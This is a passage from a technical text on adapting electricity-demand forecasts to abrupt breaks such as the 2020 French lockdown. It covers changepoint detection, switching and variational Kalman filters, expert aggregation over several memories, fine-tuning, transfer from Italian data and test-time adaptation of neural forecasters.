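$$C_t=\max\left(0,\;C_{t-1}-\frac{e_t}{\sigma}-k\right),$$

and raises an alarm when it exceeds a threshold $h$. A second sum with the opposite sign detects rises. The allowance $k$ pulls the sum back to zero in normal times, so only errors that keep the same sign accumulate. With the common choice $k=0.5$ and $h=5$, and independent errors, a false alarm occurs about every 465 days. A lasting drop of $2\sigma$ triggers the alarm after four days on average, and one of $0.5\sigma$ after 38.

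### Why the tests come late

A test for past breaks needs enough data on both sides of the candidate date, so searches over unknown dates usually exclude the first and last 15% of the sample. With 3,000 days of French data before the first lockdown, 16 March 2020 would have become an eligible break date only in August 2021. With a 5% exclusion, it would have become eligible in August 2020, three months after that lockdown ended.

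Testing the latest errors every morning avoids this wait but produces false alarms, about one every 20 days for a 5% test on each day's error. CUSUM makes false alarms rare but takes longer to detect a break. In the earlier example, applying the break covariance three days late more than doubled the added error.

A test result is also poorly suited to forecasting, because it leads to no correction the day before the alarm and a full correction the day after. If a break is 30% likely, the forecast with the smallest expected squared error makes 30% of the correction that would be right if the break were certain. Except in the versions that need the least computation, the methods below replace this yes-or-no decision with a gradual correction.

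### Run-length methods

The run length is the number of observations since the last break. Ryan Adams and David MacKay published the standard method in 2007. It keeps a probability for every possible run length, and for each one a separate estimate of the coefficients from the data since that break. Every day, a regime continues with probability $1-\kappa$ or gives way to a new one with probability $\kappa$, the hazard rate. The weight of each run length is updated as follows:

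$$
\begin{aligned}
w_t(r+1)&=(1-\kappa)\,w_{t-1}(r)\;p(y_t\mid\text{last } r \text{ observations}),\\
w_t(1)&=\kappa\;p(y_t\mid\text{prior})\sum_r w_{t-1}(r).
\end{aligned}
$$

A run length gains weight if its forecast gave the observed demand a high probability. The second line starts a new regime, in which the coefficients return to a broad prior distribution. Dividing the weights by their sum gives probabilities, and the final forecast is the average of the forecasts for all run lengths, weighted by these probabilities.

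In the shock from the previous section, the error is $-2.8\sigma$ every day, the break variance is $6\sigma^2$ and the prior is centred on the old level. If the hazard rate is 1/1000, roughly one break every three years, the probability that a break has happened is 1% after the first day, 28% after the second and 94% after the third. The forecast is then $0.03\sigma$, $0.7\sigma$ and $2.5\sigma$ below the old level. With a hazard rate of 1/100, the probabilities are 10%, 80% and 99%, but the forecast also reacts more to ordinary noise.

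The method has no category for outliers. A single error of $-5\sigma$, caused for example by a large strike, is enough to raise the probability of a break to 94%, since such an error is almost impossible under the old regime with normal noise. Duran-Martin (2025), in *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning*, found that the standard method divided the data into too many regimes in a simulation with heavy-tailed noise, and tested a robust version that limits the influence of extreme observations.

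The number of possible run lengths grows by one every day, so most implementations keep only the few likeliest. The cheapest keeps one, and either continues the regime or resets the coefficients to the prior. A reset discards more than the French break covariance, which widened the uncertainty but kept the old estimates. Duran-Martin proposes a compromise. Let $\nu$ be the probability that the regime continues, $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ the current mean and covariance of the coefficients, and $\mu_0$ and $\Sigma_0$ those of the prior. As long as $\nu$ is above a threshold, the filter uses

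$$\nu\mu+(1-\nu)\mu_0\quad\text{and}\quad\nu^2\Sigma+(1-\nu^2)\Sigma_0 ,$$

and it resets completely only below the threshold. Small doubts about the regime therefore produce a small amount of forgetting.

The thesis tests these methods on hour-ahead forecasts of the city-sized load from the competition that de Vilmarest and Goude won. The model is a neural network with two hidden layers of four units, and the filters update its coefficients every hour. The thesis tunes the methods on the first 300 hours and then runs them from 2017 to November 2020.

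Demand changed around 7 March 2020. The compromise method and a plain filter with constant state noise adapted fastest and kept their errors low. The single-run-length method with full resets was slower. Oddly, it reset about twice a day before 7 March and not at all afterwards, so its run length kept growing.

Duran-Martin suggests that the changes were not abrupt enough for the method to detect. Another explanation is that the method had been treating the daily cycle as a series of breaks. A detector can only find breaks relative to its model. The thesis lists only weather variables as inputs, so the network had little information about the time of day and was already wrong twice a day. The daily cycle was much flatter after 7 March, which would look like the start of a calm regime.

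Keeping more run lengths sometimes helps the standard method. In a simulated classification task where coefficients drifted and occasionally jumped, it overtook the compromise once it kept more than three run lengths, but in another task with only drift it never caught up. Over the whole electricity series, the compromise had the lowest mean absolute error, but the plain filter also did well, which suggests that constant state noise is often enough with 24 observations a day.

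### Switching Kalman filters

A switching filter runs several Kalman filters side by side, each with its own assumption about the current regime, and estimates which assumption fits. Harrison and Stevens gave an early example, with four possible explanations of a surprising observation. The regimes can differ only in the size of the state noise, for example $Q=q_iI$ with a small $q_i$ for calm periods and a large one for breaks.

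Let $\pi_{ij}$ be the probability of moving from regime $i$ to regime $j$ overnight, and $m_{i,t-1}$ the probability of regime $i$ after yesterday's observation. Today's probabilities are

$$m_{j,t}\;\propto\;\Big(\sum_i\pi_{ij}\,m_{i,t-1}\Big)\;\mathcal N(e_{j,t};\,0,\,v_{j,t}),$$

where $e_{j,t}$ and $v_{j,t}$ are the error and forecast variance of filter $j$. A filter with a large $q$ has a wide forecast distribution. It is therefore penalised a little on quiet days and gains a lot on the day of a large error.

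An exact calculation must track every possible sequence of regimes. With five regimes, there are $5^{10}$, or nearly ten million, sequences after ten days. The interacting multiple model filter, a common approximation from 1988, merges these sequences every day. Before each forecast, it starts each regime's filter from an average of all the filters' coefficient estimates, weighted by how likely each regime was to have come before that filter's regime.

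Wang and colleagues ran such a filter on French daily demand with five values of $q$ between $10^{-8}$ and 1. On 14 March 2020 the two smallest values together had a probability of 78%. The probability of the middle value, $10^{-4}$, rose from 20% to 53% by 17 March and peaked at 57% a day later. The two largest values never had much probability, with 8% between them on 17 March. The filter thus responded to the change within days without being given its date, though it gave the most weight to a moderate speed of adaptation.

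### VIKING

A switching filter can choose only among the values of $Q$ on its list. VIKING, the filter that de Vilmarest and Wintenberger propose, treats both variances as hidden quantities that move over time, like the coefficients. The augmented model is

$$
\begin{aligned}
y_t&=x_t^\top\theta_t+\varepsilon_t, &\varepsilon_t&\sim\mathcal N(0,\,e^{a_t}),\\
\theta_t&=\theta_{t-1}+\eta_t, &\eta_t&\sim\mathcal N(0,\,f(b_t)),\\
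a_t&=a_{t-1}+\text{noise}, &&\text{variance }\rho_a,\\
b_t&=b_{t-1}+\text{noise}, &&\text{variance }\rho_b .
\end{aligned}
$$

The observation noise variance is $e^{a_t}$ and the state noise covariance is $f(b_t)$. The forecaster no longer sets them directly, but chooses $\rho_a$ and $\rho_b$, which control how fast they can change. In the simplest version, one number $b_t$ determines the state noise of all coefficients, while in another each coefficient has its own number.

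The exact distribution of $\theta_t$, $a_t$ and $b_t$ given the data has no usable formula. VIKING approximates it by a variational method. Every day, it looks for three independent normal distributions, one each for $\theta_t$, $a_t$ and $b_t$, whose product is as close as possible to the exact distribution. The measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero only if the two are identical. The three distributions depend on each other, so the filter improves them in turn:

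1. Given the current beliefs about the variances, it updates the coefficients with a formula like the Kalman filter's.
2. It raises $a_t$ if the error that remains after this correction is larger than the assumed noise, and lowers it if the error is smaller.
3. It raises $b_t$ if the coefficients moved further than the assumed state noise made likely.

VIKING's first step differs from that of an ordinary filter because it accounts for uncertainty in the variances. It replaces the average of $P+Q$, where $P$ is the uncertainty left from the day before, with the inverse of the average of $(P+Q)^{-1}$. Suppose there is one coefficient with $P=0.1$ and $\sigma^2=1$, and $Q$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The average of $P+Q$ is 0.6, which gives a gain of 0.38. VIKING's value is 0.18, which gives a gain of 0.15. VIKING therefore takes small steps until there is fairly strong evidence that the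 coefficients are moving.

De Vilmarest and Wintenberger wanted this caution, which is also why they use $f(b)=\log(1+b)$, with 0 for negative $b$, instead of an exponential for the state noise. With an exponential, uncertainty about $b_t$ could make the steps larger. They accept that if the true variances are constant, a filter that learns their exact values should eventually do better, because VIKING always lets the variances change and so always leaves some uncertainty about them.

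VIKING still has to divide an unexpectedly large forecast error between $a_t$ and $b_t$. The first day of large errors gives no evidence for one over the other, so the split depends on the starting values and on $\rho_a$ and $\rho_b$. If much of the error goes into $a_t$, the gain falls when it should rise.

### Aggregation over several memories

A forecaster can avoid estimating the variances by running several versions of a model that adapt at different speeds and giving more weight to those that have recently forecast well. Wang and colleagues call their version MELO (memory-hedged exponentially weighted least-squares online aggregation).

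It starts from seven forecasts: the previous day's load, a linear regression, two tree-based models, an additive model and two neural networks. The models were fitted to data from 2012 to 2018 and then frozen. A weighted average of these forecasts always lies between the lowest and the highest of them, so if all seven are 5 GW too high, every weighted average is also 5 GW too high.

The corrections described earlier solve this problem because they are regressions with a constant, so they can produce a forecast outside that range. MELO runs sixteen of them. Fifteen have nominal memories between 20 and 5,000 days, each about 1.5 times as long as the last, and the other has unlimited memory. Together with the seven raw forecasts, they make a pool of 23.

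A rule called MLpol sets the weights. Let $\hat y_s$ be the combined forecast for day $s$ and $\tilde y_{s,j}$ the forecast of member $j$. Each member has a running score,

$$R_{t-1,j}=\sum_{s<t}2(\hat y_s-y_s)(\hat y_s-\tilde y_{s,j}),$$

and its weight on day $t$ is its score divided by the sum of all positive scores. Members with negative scores get no weight. Suppose the combined forecast is 58 GW and demand turns out to be 55. A member that forecast 56 gains $2\times3\times2=12$ points, and one that forecast 60 loses 12. The rule has no learning rate to tune.

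The scores are never discounted, but the weights can still change quickly after a break because points grow with the square of the errors. A day with errors 3.5 times the usual size counts about twelve times as much as an ordinary day. The computation for the 746 days of the French test took less than ten seconds on a desktop computer.

#### The error bound

The theory compares the total squared error of a correction over $T$ days with that of any sequence of coefficients $u_1,\dots,u_T$, including sequences chosen with hindsight. Let $h=1/(1-\lambda)$ be the nominal memory and $d$ the number of inputs, here eight. The total movement of the coefficients is $P_T=\sum_t\lVert u_t-u_{t-1}\rVert$. Up to smaller terms, Wang and colleagues prove that

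$$\text{loss of the correction}\;\le\;\text{loss of }u\;+\;\frac{C_1\,d\,T}{h}\;+\;C_2\,h\,P_T .$$

The term with $h$ in the denominator is the price of estimating $d$ coefficients from a limited memory, and it falls as the memory gets longer. The last term is the price of remembering data from before the coefficients moved. Each movement hurts for about $h$ days, so it grows with the memory. The sum is smallest at

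$$h^*=\sqrt{\frac{C_1\,d\,T}{C_2\,P_T}} .$$

If the movement per day is four times as large, the best memory is therefore half as long. Brock and Nagler's bound for windows has the same structure, but it allows the coefficients to drift, jump or do both.

MELO uses a grid of memories because $P_T$ is not known in advance. Neighbouring memories differ by a factor of about 1.5, so any $h^*$ between 20 and 5,000 is within a factor of 1.22 of one on the grid, which keeps the sum of the two terms within about 2% of its minimum. Combining the pool adds a term of at most $C_3\sqrt{23\,T}$. For long series, MELO is therefore guaranteed to do nearly as well as both the best raw forecast and the best single memory on the grid.

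The guarantee assumes that demand, the forecasts and the fitted coefficients stay within fixed limits. The bound's constants depend on these limits, so it does not give an error in megawatts. It also covers only the total over the whole period, not the first week after a break. It compares MELO with one memory for all $T$ days, whereas in the French data the best memory changed from regime to regime.

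#### The test on French demand

The test used the same daily French series and period as the TabICL runs described earlier, with observed temperatures and no information about lockdowns. The table gives the RMSE in megawatts. All rows with "raw forecasts" also use MLpol to combine the pool.

| Method | Before lockdown (441 days) | Lockdown (56 days) | After (249 days) | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
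| Raw forecasts only | 691 | 2,453 | 907 | 1,004 |
| Best single memory overall, chosen afterwards | 658 | 1,168 | 585 | 688 |
| Sixteen corrections only | 654 | 1,074 | 584 | 673 |
| MELO (raw forecasts and corrections) | 623 | 1,086 | 579 | 656 |
| Raw forecasts and VIKING | 634 | 1,185 | 600 | 681 |
| Raw forecasts and switching filter | 637 | 1,277 | 649 | 709 |
| Switching filter only | 671 | 1,087 | 605 | 691 |

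MELO's error in the lockdown was 56% lower than that of the combined raw forecasts, but still 1.7 times its error before the lockdown. The best memory was far shorter in the lockdown than before or after it. The 5,000-day memory had a 45% higher RMSE than the best one in the lockdown, and the 20-day memory had a 13% higher RMSE than the best one before it. Over the whole period, MELO had a lower error than a forecaster who knew the best memory for each of the three regimes in advance (656 against 663 MW), because the raw forecasts still improved its accuracy in quiet times.

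MELO adapted to the lockdown by moving weight from its five most flexible models (the trees, the additive model and the neural networks) to the corrections. The five models had 41% of the weight before the lockdown and 2.4% during it, when the corrections had 88%, half of that on corrections with memories shorter than 100 days. Among the raw forecasts, only the crudest, the previous day's load, gained weight, rising from 0.5% to 9.7%. After the lockdown, the five models recovered only to 12%.

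### MELO against the adaptive filters

The adaptive filters use the same eight inputs as the corrections, and their settings were tuned on 2018 data. MELO had the lowest RMSE in every period among the pools that include the raw forecasts. It beat VIKING by 25 MW over the whole period, with a 95% bootstrap interval of 2 to 51 MW. In the lockdown it beat VIKING by 99 MW, but the interval runs from −144 to 181 MW, so 56 days are too few to say which is better in a break. The difference between adapting and not adapting is more than ten times as large.

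Wang and colleagues tested a restricted version of VIKING. They used one $b_t$ for all eight coefficients, so the level could not vary more than the weights on the forecasts, and they set $\rho_a$ to zero, which makes the variance of the observation noise an unknown constant. A version with a separate $b_t$ for each coefficient might have done better. They ran three VIKING filters with different values of $\rho_b$, and during the lockdown MLpol gave 40% of the weight to the least responsive and 9% to the most responsive. Letting $Q$ react faster evidently increased the error from noise by more than it reduced the error from bias.

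Another variational filter in the test shows how a break can be confused with noise. Every day it re-estimates the noise variance and the uncertainty of the coefficients. A break should raise the coefficient uncertainty, but during the lockdown this rose by 16% in the most responsive of three versions and fell by about 1% in the other two. Part of the shock was absorbed into the noise estimate instead.

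By itself, the switching filter did as well as MELO in the lockdown, but it did much worse with the raw forecasts added. Wang and colleagues think this is because the filter blends its regimes internally and passes on a single forecast, while MELO gives MLpol access to all sixteen speeds. This is plausible but hard to confirm from one break.

### When the gains vanish

MELO adds little when the base models make similar errors. Wang and colleagues also tested it on predicting temperatures at weather stations and arrival times of food deliveries. The errors of the four base models had average correlations of 0.97 and 0.98 in these tasks, and MELO improved on the combined raw forecasts by only 0.3% and 0.2%. In the French data, the average correlation was 0.43 and the improvement was 35%. If every model misses by the same amount, reweighting can't help. Wang and colleagues suggest expecting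 little improvement when the correlation is above 0.95 and more when it is below 0.7.

Correlated errors probably don't fully explain the small gains, because the constant in the corrections can remove a shared bias. Wang and colleagues also tested every possible subset of the seven forecasts on the French data. The corrections helped in every case, and they helped most, by about 570 MW on average, when the pool had only one forecast. In the lockdown, MELO did almost as well with two forecasts as with seven. The temperature test covered only July 2023, and neither series is known to contain anything like a lockdown, so the lack of a break may explain the small gains just as well as the lack of variety does.

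The French result is also limited to one severe break in one country, and the daily average hides the change in how demand varied over the day. The base models had not been refitted since 2018, so some of the gain comes from correcting the errors that normally build up as a model ages. Wang and colleagues leave tests with regularly refitted models to future work.

### When everyone knows the date

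None of these methods used the news, which would have helped considerably in March 2020. In the run-length example, a forecaster who hears of the lockdown can raise the hazard rate to 1/2 for its first day. After one error of $-2.8\sigma$, the probability of a break is then 92% instead of 1%, and the next forecast moves down by $2.2\sigma$ instead of $0.03\sigma$. Over the second, third and fourth days, the squared error added to the noise is $0.4\sigma^2$ instead of $12\sigma^2$. This reduction is modest when spread over a 56-day lockdown, but it comes in the days when the grid operator most needs a usable forecast.

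The announcement can be wrong about the size of the break, as it was for the second lockdown, but this does little harm to the forecast. If the first day's error is an ordinary $-0.5\sigma$, the probability of a break falls to 30% and the forecast moves by $0.13\sigma$. An announced date therefore works better as a temporary rise in the hazard rate, or as a break covariance, than as a fixed correction.

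A pool such as MELO's can also include outside information as one more forecast. When Wang and colleagues added the TabICL forecast that uses the government response index, and let the corrections use the index too, the RMSE during lockdown fell from 1,086 to 896 MW.

News is just as useful for preventing a reaction. Before an announced one-day strike, the forecaster can set the hazard rate to zero. An error of $-5\sigma$ then does not reset the run length, whereas with a hazard rate of 1/1000 the method would have put a 94% probability on a new regime.

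## Fine-tuning a fitted model on post-break data

Most of the filters and corrections described so far adapt ten coefficients or fewer and leave the fitted curves unchanged. Fine-tuning can change every coefficient of a model. It continues training from the old coefficients on a small set of new data, using gradient descent. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the coefficients a little in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest. If gradient descent ran long enough, it would reach the least-squares fit to the new data alone. The forecaster stops well before that, so the result lies between the old coefficients and the new fit.

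Fine-tuning uses no old data, so the old days matter only through the coefficients they produced. Refitting the model to all the data gives the old days far more weight than the few new ones. A Kalman filter also starts from the old coefficients, but it uses each observation once and keeps a covariance matrix that sets how far each coefficient moves. Fine-tuning goes over the same new days many times and ignores how precisely the old data had determined each coefficient. Transfer between places applies the same algebra to old data from somewhere else, such as another country or group of customers.

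### The French procedure

Obst and colleagues fine-tuned the whole additive model, spline weights included. They repeated these steps for every forecast day:

1. Start from the coefficients fitted to data up to August 2019.
2. Compute the gradient of the sum of squared errors on the new days observed so far.
3. Move the coefficients against the gradient, multiplied by a step size $\alpha$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been $K$ moves, then forecast.

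The next day, Obst and colleagues started again from the 2019 coefficients, with one more day of data. Let $X$ be the matrix of inputs, with one row for each new day, and let $\lambda_{\max}$ and $\lambda_{\min}$ be the largest and smallest eigenvalues of $X^\top X$. Gradient descent converges fastest with a step of $2/(\lambda_{\max}+\lambda_{\min})$. They used a fifth of this, since full convergence would erase what the model had learned from the old data. They found that the exact step size mattered little and that values of $K$ between 50 and 100 often gave good results. In the first month of lockdown, the fine-tuned model had an RMSE of 1,917 MW, close to the best filter's 1,902 MW.

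### How far the coefficients move

With the squared error halved, which simplifies the formulas, one step of gradient descent is

$$\beta_{k+1}=\beta_k-\alpha X^\top(X\beta_k-y).$$

The least-squares fit to the new data, $\hat\beta_{\text{new}}$, satisfies $X^\top X\hat\beta_{\text{new}}=X^\top y$. Substituting this gives

$$\beta_{k+1}-\hat\beta_{\text{new}}=(I-\alpha X^\top X)(\beta_k-\hat\beta_{\text{new}}).$$

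Every step thus multiplies the distance to the new fit by the same matrix. An eigenvector of $X^\top X$ is a combination of coefficients, and its eigenvalue $\lambda$ measures how much information the new data contain about that combination. Along an eigenvector, each step multiplies the distance by $1-\alpha\lambda$, so a share $(1-\alpha\lambda)^K$ remains after $K$ steps. *Transfer Learning for Linear Regression* (Obst, Ghattas and colleagues, 2021) proves this formula for fine-tuned regressions.

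When the model has more coefficients than there are new days, as the French model did during the lockdown, $\lambda_{\min}$ is zero and the step size is $0.4/\lambda_{\max}$. The table shows how much of the distance to the new fit the procedure covers. The last column is for a ridge regression, which I explain below the table.

| Eigenvalue, relative to the largest | 50 steps | 100 steps | Ridge penalty matched to 50 steps |
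|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 87% | 98% | 67% |
| 0.01 | 18% | 33% | 17% |
| 0.001 | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Stopping early therefore works like a filter on the evidence. The model adopts the new fit where the new data are informative and keeps the old coefficients where they are not. A spline weight that affects the forecast only below freezing has an eigenvalue of zero if no new day was that cold, and it doesn't move however many steps the forecaster takes. (Obst and colleagues write their loss without the factor of one half. Taken literally, this doubles every step, so 50 steps move the weak directions as far as 100 steps do in the table.)

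A ridge regression towards the old coefficients does nearly the same thing in one calculation. It minimises

$$\tfrac12\|y-X\beta\|^2+\tfrac{\kappa}{2}\|\beta-\hat\beta_{\text{old}}\|^2$$

and closes a share $\lambda/(\lambda+\kappa)$ of the distance along each eigenvector. For weak directions the two methods agree if $\kappa=1/(\alpha K)$, so more steps correspond to a smaller penalty. This also links fine-tuning to the break covariance, since the penalty $\kappa$ is equivalent to a break covariance of $1/\kappa$ on every coefficient. The best penalty was $\sigma^2/\delta^2$ for a jump of size $\delta$, so a forecaster who expects a large jump should take more steps.

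As days accumulate, $\lambda_{\max}$ grows and the French step size shrinks in proportion, so with a fixed $K$ the shares in the table stay about the same. Along a direction with a relative eigenvalue of 0.01, fine-tuning closes 18% of the distance with ten days of data and still only 18% with 300, although 300 days determine that direction far better. With a fixed penalty or a break covariance, the share would keep growing. A forecaster who fine-tunes for months should therefore raise $K$ over time.

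### Why only the lagged-load coefficients moved

Obst and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the first month of lockdown noticeably changed only the coefficients on the lagged loads. One reason is that the lockdown changed the weekly pattern.

The temperature curves may also have stayed the same because gradient descent depends on the units of the inputs. A lagged load in megawatts is a number around 50,000, while a spline basis function is typically between 0 and 1. If the inputs entered the model in these units, the eigenvalues for the lagged loads were more than a hundred million times as large as those for the curves, and a step small enough for the lagged loads left the curves almost unchanged. Even with loads in gigawatts, 50 steps would move the curves only a few per cent of the way to their best fit on the new data. The lack of change in the curves is therefore weak evidence that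 the lockdown left the response to temperature unchanged.

In effect, the procedure re-estimated eight coefficients: seven on the previous day's load, one for each day of the week, and one on the load a week earlier. If the lagged loads are all about the same size, the directions that change one weekday's coefficient relative to another's have an eigenvalue one eighth of the largest, and 50 steps close 92% of the distance along them. Fine-tuning can therefore adjust the weekday coefficients separately, which is an advantage over the filter with frozen effects, which scales all seven by a single multiplier.

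Suppose the forecast for Monday 16 March, the first day of new data, is 6 GW too high, and that the loads of the previous day and the previous Monday were both 50 GW. With this single observation, fine-tuning removes almost all of the error by lowering the Monday coefficient and the weekly coefficient by 0.06 each. Of these two, only the weekly coefficient applies on Tuesday, so Tuesday's forecast falls by 3 GW, half of Monday's error, in addition to the effect of Monday's lower load. The same would happen after a one-day strike, because the procedure does not distinguish a break from an outlier.

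### When the old coefficients are worth keeping

Fine-tuning can be worse than the old model, or worse than a model fitted only to the new data. For a single coefficient, it takes a weighted average of the old and new estimates, like the best mix calculated earlier, but the step size and $K$ set the weights. With an almost exact old level and five days of new data, moving halfway from the old estimate to the new one is better than using either for jumps between about $0.26\sigma$ and $0.77\sigma$. After a much larger jump, such as that of the lockdown, moving halfway would be far better than not moving but worse than moving all the way.

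A forecast depends on many coefficients at once, so the benefit varies with the day's inputs $x$. Obst, Ghattas and colleagues define the transfer gain as the expected squared error of the model fitted to the new data alone, minus that of the fine-tuned model:

$$\Delta_K(x)=\mathbb E\big[(y-x^\top\hat\beta_{\text{new}})^2\big]-\mathbb E\big[(y-x^\top\hat\beta_K)^2\big].$$

If the old data come mostly from summer, the gain can be positive on a warm day and negative on a cold one. The exact formula contains the true jump and noise variances, and replacing them with estimates worked poorly. The paper therefore uses a statistical test instead.

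Write $\Sigma=X^\top X$ for the new data, $\Sigma_{\text{old}}$ for the same matrix on the old data, and $A=I-\alpha\Sigma$. The test statistic is

$$\psi_K(x)=\frac{\hat\sigma_{\text{new}}^2}{\hat\sigma_{\text{old}}^2}\cdot\frac{x^\top\big(\Sigma^{-1}-(I-A^K)\Sigma^{-1}(I-A^K)\big)x-\rho^2\|A^Kx\|^2}{x^\top A^K\Sigma_{\text{old}}^{-1}A^Kx}.$$

The first term in the numerator is the variance that fine-tuning avoids by stopping short of the noisy new fit. The second is the largest bias that what remains of the old coefficients could cause, given that the coefficients jumped by at most $\rho$ noise standard deviations. The denominator is the variance from the old estimate. If the statistic exceeds the chosen quantile of an F distribution, the forecaster uses the fine-tuned model for that day. Otherwise, the forecaster uses the model fitted to the new data.

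Obst, Ghattas and colleagues tried the test on a six-coefficient regression for the 8 a.m. load in two zones of a US forecasting competition. In one experiment, the old data covered April to September 2004 in one zone, and the new data covered September to December in the other. The models then forecast all of 2005 in the second zone. The test mostly chose the fine-tuned model for the months the old data covered and the new model for the cold months. Combining the forecasts this way was more accurate than using either model alone. When the old data covered a full year, the test improved on the fine-tuned model only marginally.

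The test has several limitations after a break. It needs the size of the jump, $\rho$, as an input, and the paper typically searches for $\rho$ between $10^{-5}$ and 1, whereas the lockdown moved the level of French demand by about 2.5 noise standard deviations. With very many gradient steps, the test nearly always favours the fine-tuned model, even though the gain shrinks to zero. It also requires more new days than coefficients and, according to the paper, can't yet be used with additive models. Above all, it compares fine-tuning with a model fitted to the new data, and there is hardly any new data in the first weeks of a regime. A forecaster in March 2020 would have wanted a comparison with the old model.

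### What to tune

Fine-tuning every coefficient works only if something keeps the ones that the post-break data determine poorly near their fitted values. Tuning fewer coefficients also limits the movement. For example, de Vilmarest and Goude applied their filter to the last layer of a neural network. Obst, Ghattas and colleagues leave open which subset of coefficients to transfer in a linear model.

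A third option, called residual stacking, is to leave the old model unchanged and train a second one on its errors. *Hierarchical transfer learning with applications for electricity load forecasting* (2021) does this for French demand. The old model is the usual additive model, fitted to data up to August 2019. The second is a random forest, an average of 500 decision trees, each grown on a random sample of the data. From 16 March 2020, the forest was retrained daily on the additive model's errors since that date, and the forecast was the sum of the two models' predictions. The table gives the errors of this combined forecast.

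| Model | 16 March to 11 May 2020 | 12 May to 17 September 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Additive model alone | 4.82%, 2,838 MW | 1.84%, 1,045 MW |
| With a random forest on its errors | 2.41%, 1,813 MW | 1.03%, 592 MW |

A random forest suits this task because it predicts an average of past errors, so even when trained on only a few days of data, it never produces a correction larger than the largest recent error. For the same reason, it lags behind a shift that is still growing, as the French one was in the second half of March. It can also find interactions that the additive model leaves out, such as an error that occurs only on Monday mornings.

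The forest's inputs included the estimated effects from the additive model, which were among the most useful. They also included the government response index and Google's data on how many people visited workplaces, shops and other places, which arrived about a week late. The index and the Google data became more important as the forest gathered data. The additive model used neither, so the halving of the MAPE reflects new information as well as a new method. The same paper used expert aggregation to combine forests for the twelve mainland regions with the national ones, which lowered the lockdown MAPE further, to 2.08% in the best version.

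### Borrowing from Italy

None of these methods can correct the first day of a break, because there are no new data yet. But Italy had locked down on 9 March 2020, a week before France, and Obst and colleagues used that week as a preview. They fitted a similar additive model to Italian demand from 2015 to 2019 and fine-tuned it on Italian data from 28 February onwards. The difference between its new and old coefficients, $\hat\delta^{\text{IT}}$, describes what the lockdown changed. The French forecast then uses

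$$\hat\beta^{\text{FR}}+\rho\,\hat\delta^{\text{IT}},$$

where $\rho$ is now the ratio of French to Italian demand over a year. They didn't transfer changes in the time-of-year effect, which is specific to each country.

On 16 and 17 March, the RMSE of this forecast was 1,984 MW, compared with 2,674 MW for the dynamic filter with a break covariance and 3,005 MW for the unadapted model. Two days are a small sample, but they are the days when a forecaster has the least information, and using the Italian data reduced the unadapted model's error by a third.

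The advantage did not last. Italian demand recovered faster than French demand in the second month, and the transferred change kept following Italy. From 16 April to 7 June, the Italian-based forecast had a MAPE of 6.09%, about twice the 3.12% of the model with no adaptation. In an expert aggregation, the Italian-based forecast had a large weight at the start and lost it as the methods that learn from French data caught up.

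The scaling by $\rho$ may also have hurt. It makes sense for coefficients measured in megawatts, since demand can fall by more megawatts in a country that uses more electricity. But a coefficient on a lagged load has no units and already multiplies a French load, so it doesn't need scaling. If the lagged-load coefficients made up most of the Italian change, as they did in the French fine-tuning, the scaling made the correction too large by the ratio of the two countries' demand.

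Obst and colleagues also fine-tuned on French data starting from the Italian-adjusted coefficients. The RMSE was 1,912 MW in the first month, against 1,917 MW when starting from the ordinary French coefficients, and 905 against 938 MW afterwards. The small difference is consistent with the algebra. Where French data are informative, 50 steps remove almost all of the starting point's influence, so a better start helps only for the first few days.

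### Updating neural forecasters as data arrive

In a neural network the matrix $X^\top X$ has no fixed counterpart, because the inputs to each layer change as the layers before it train. The shares in the table above are then only a rough guide, but the practice is similar. Online forecasting methods continue to train the network as observations arrive. Test-time adaptation instead freezes the fitted network $F$ and trains small modules around it, as in

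$$\hat y=C_{\text{out}}\big(F(C_{\text{in}}(x))\big).$$

$C_{\text{in}}$ adjusts the recent history fed to the network, and $C_{\text{out}}$ adjusts the network's forecast. Both are trained by gradient steps on forecasts whose outcomes are already known.

The methods differ in their modules and in when they update them. *Towards Principled Test-Time Adaptation for Time Series Forecasting* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares several. TAFAS uses input and output modules of the kind above, PETSA makes these modules smaller with low-rank matrices, and DynaTTA varies the speed of adaptation based on an estimate of how far the data have shifted. COSA has only an output module, which also receives a short summary of recent outcomes. ELF, described in *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (Xie, Odonnat and colleagues, 2026), trains a small separate forecaster online and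 learns how to weight it against a large frozen one, which is close to expert aggregation.

Networks often forecast many steps at once, which delays the feedback. If a network forecasts the next 96 hours, the outcomes are not all known until four days later. An evaluation that ignores this delay can train the model on outcomes it is about to be scored on, which makes the measured errors too low. For example, if a model issues a 96-hour forecast every hour and is updated on all 96 outcomes before the next forecast, that next forecast covers 95 hours whose demand the model has just trained on. At a break, the model would train on the first four days of lockdown before having to forecast them. According to Wang, Xu and colleagues, two earlier studies of online forecasting, Act-Now and DSOF, criticised evaluations that score forecasts on time steps used for updates.

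Wang, Xu and colleagues find a similar overlap in COSA, which updates on one batch of forecasts before moving to the next. With a 96-hour horizon and batches of 24 hourly forecasts, the update would use outcomes from 95 of the 96 hours covered by the first forecast in the next batch.

TAFAS, PETSA and DynaTTA also use the outcomes that are known before the horizon ends. This is legitimate, but it is less clear whether it helps, since a forecaster can instead give the network the same values as recent history. Wang, Xu and colleagues compared the two uses over the same future hours and found that an early forecast, corrected after an update on the newly known values, was generally less accurate than a later forecast that had those values among its inputs. They recommend updating only on forecasts whose whole horizon has passed.

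That rule prevents leakage but slows adaptation after a break. With a 96-hour horizon, the first training example with only post-break outcomes takes four days to complete, and by then a day-ahead model of the French kind has updated several times. Xie and colleagues warn that test-time adaptation can become unstable when a regime changes abruptly, when outcomes arrive late or when the data contain anomalies. A lockdown can involve all three. Xie and colleagues also point out that forecast ranges calibrated before the updates no longer match the updated model's errors, so the forecaster has to recalibrate them too.

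### Fine-tuning foundation models

A time series foundation model is a large network pretrained on many series from different fields, which can forecast a new series without further training (zero-shot). Full fine-tuning updates all its weights on the new series. LoRA reduces the computation by freezing each weight matrix $W$ and training only a correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix with 768 rows and columns and a correction of rank 8, LoRA trains about 12,000 numbers instead of 590,000. The correction starts at zero, so training starts from the pretrained model.

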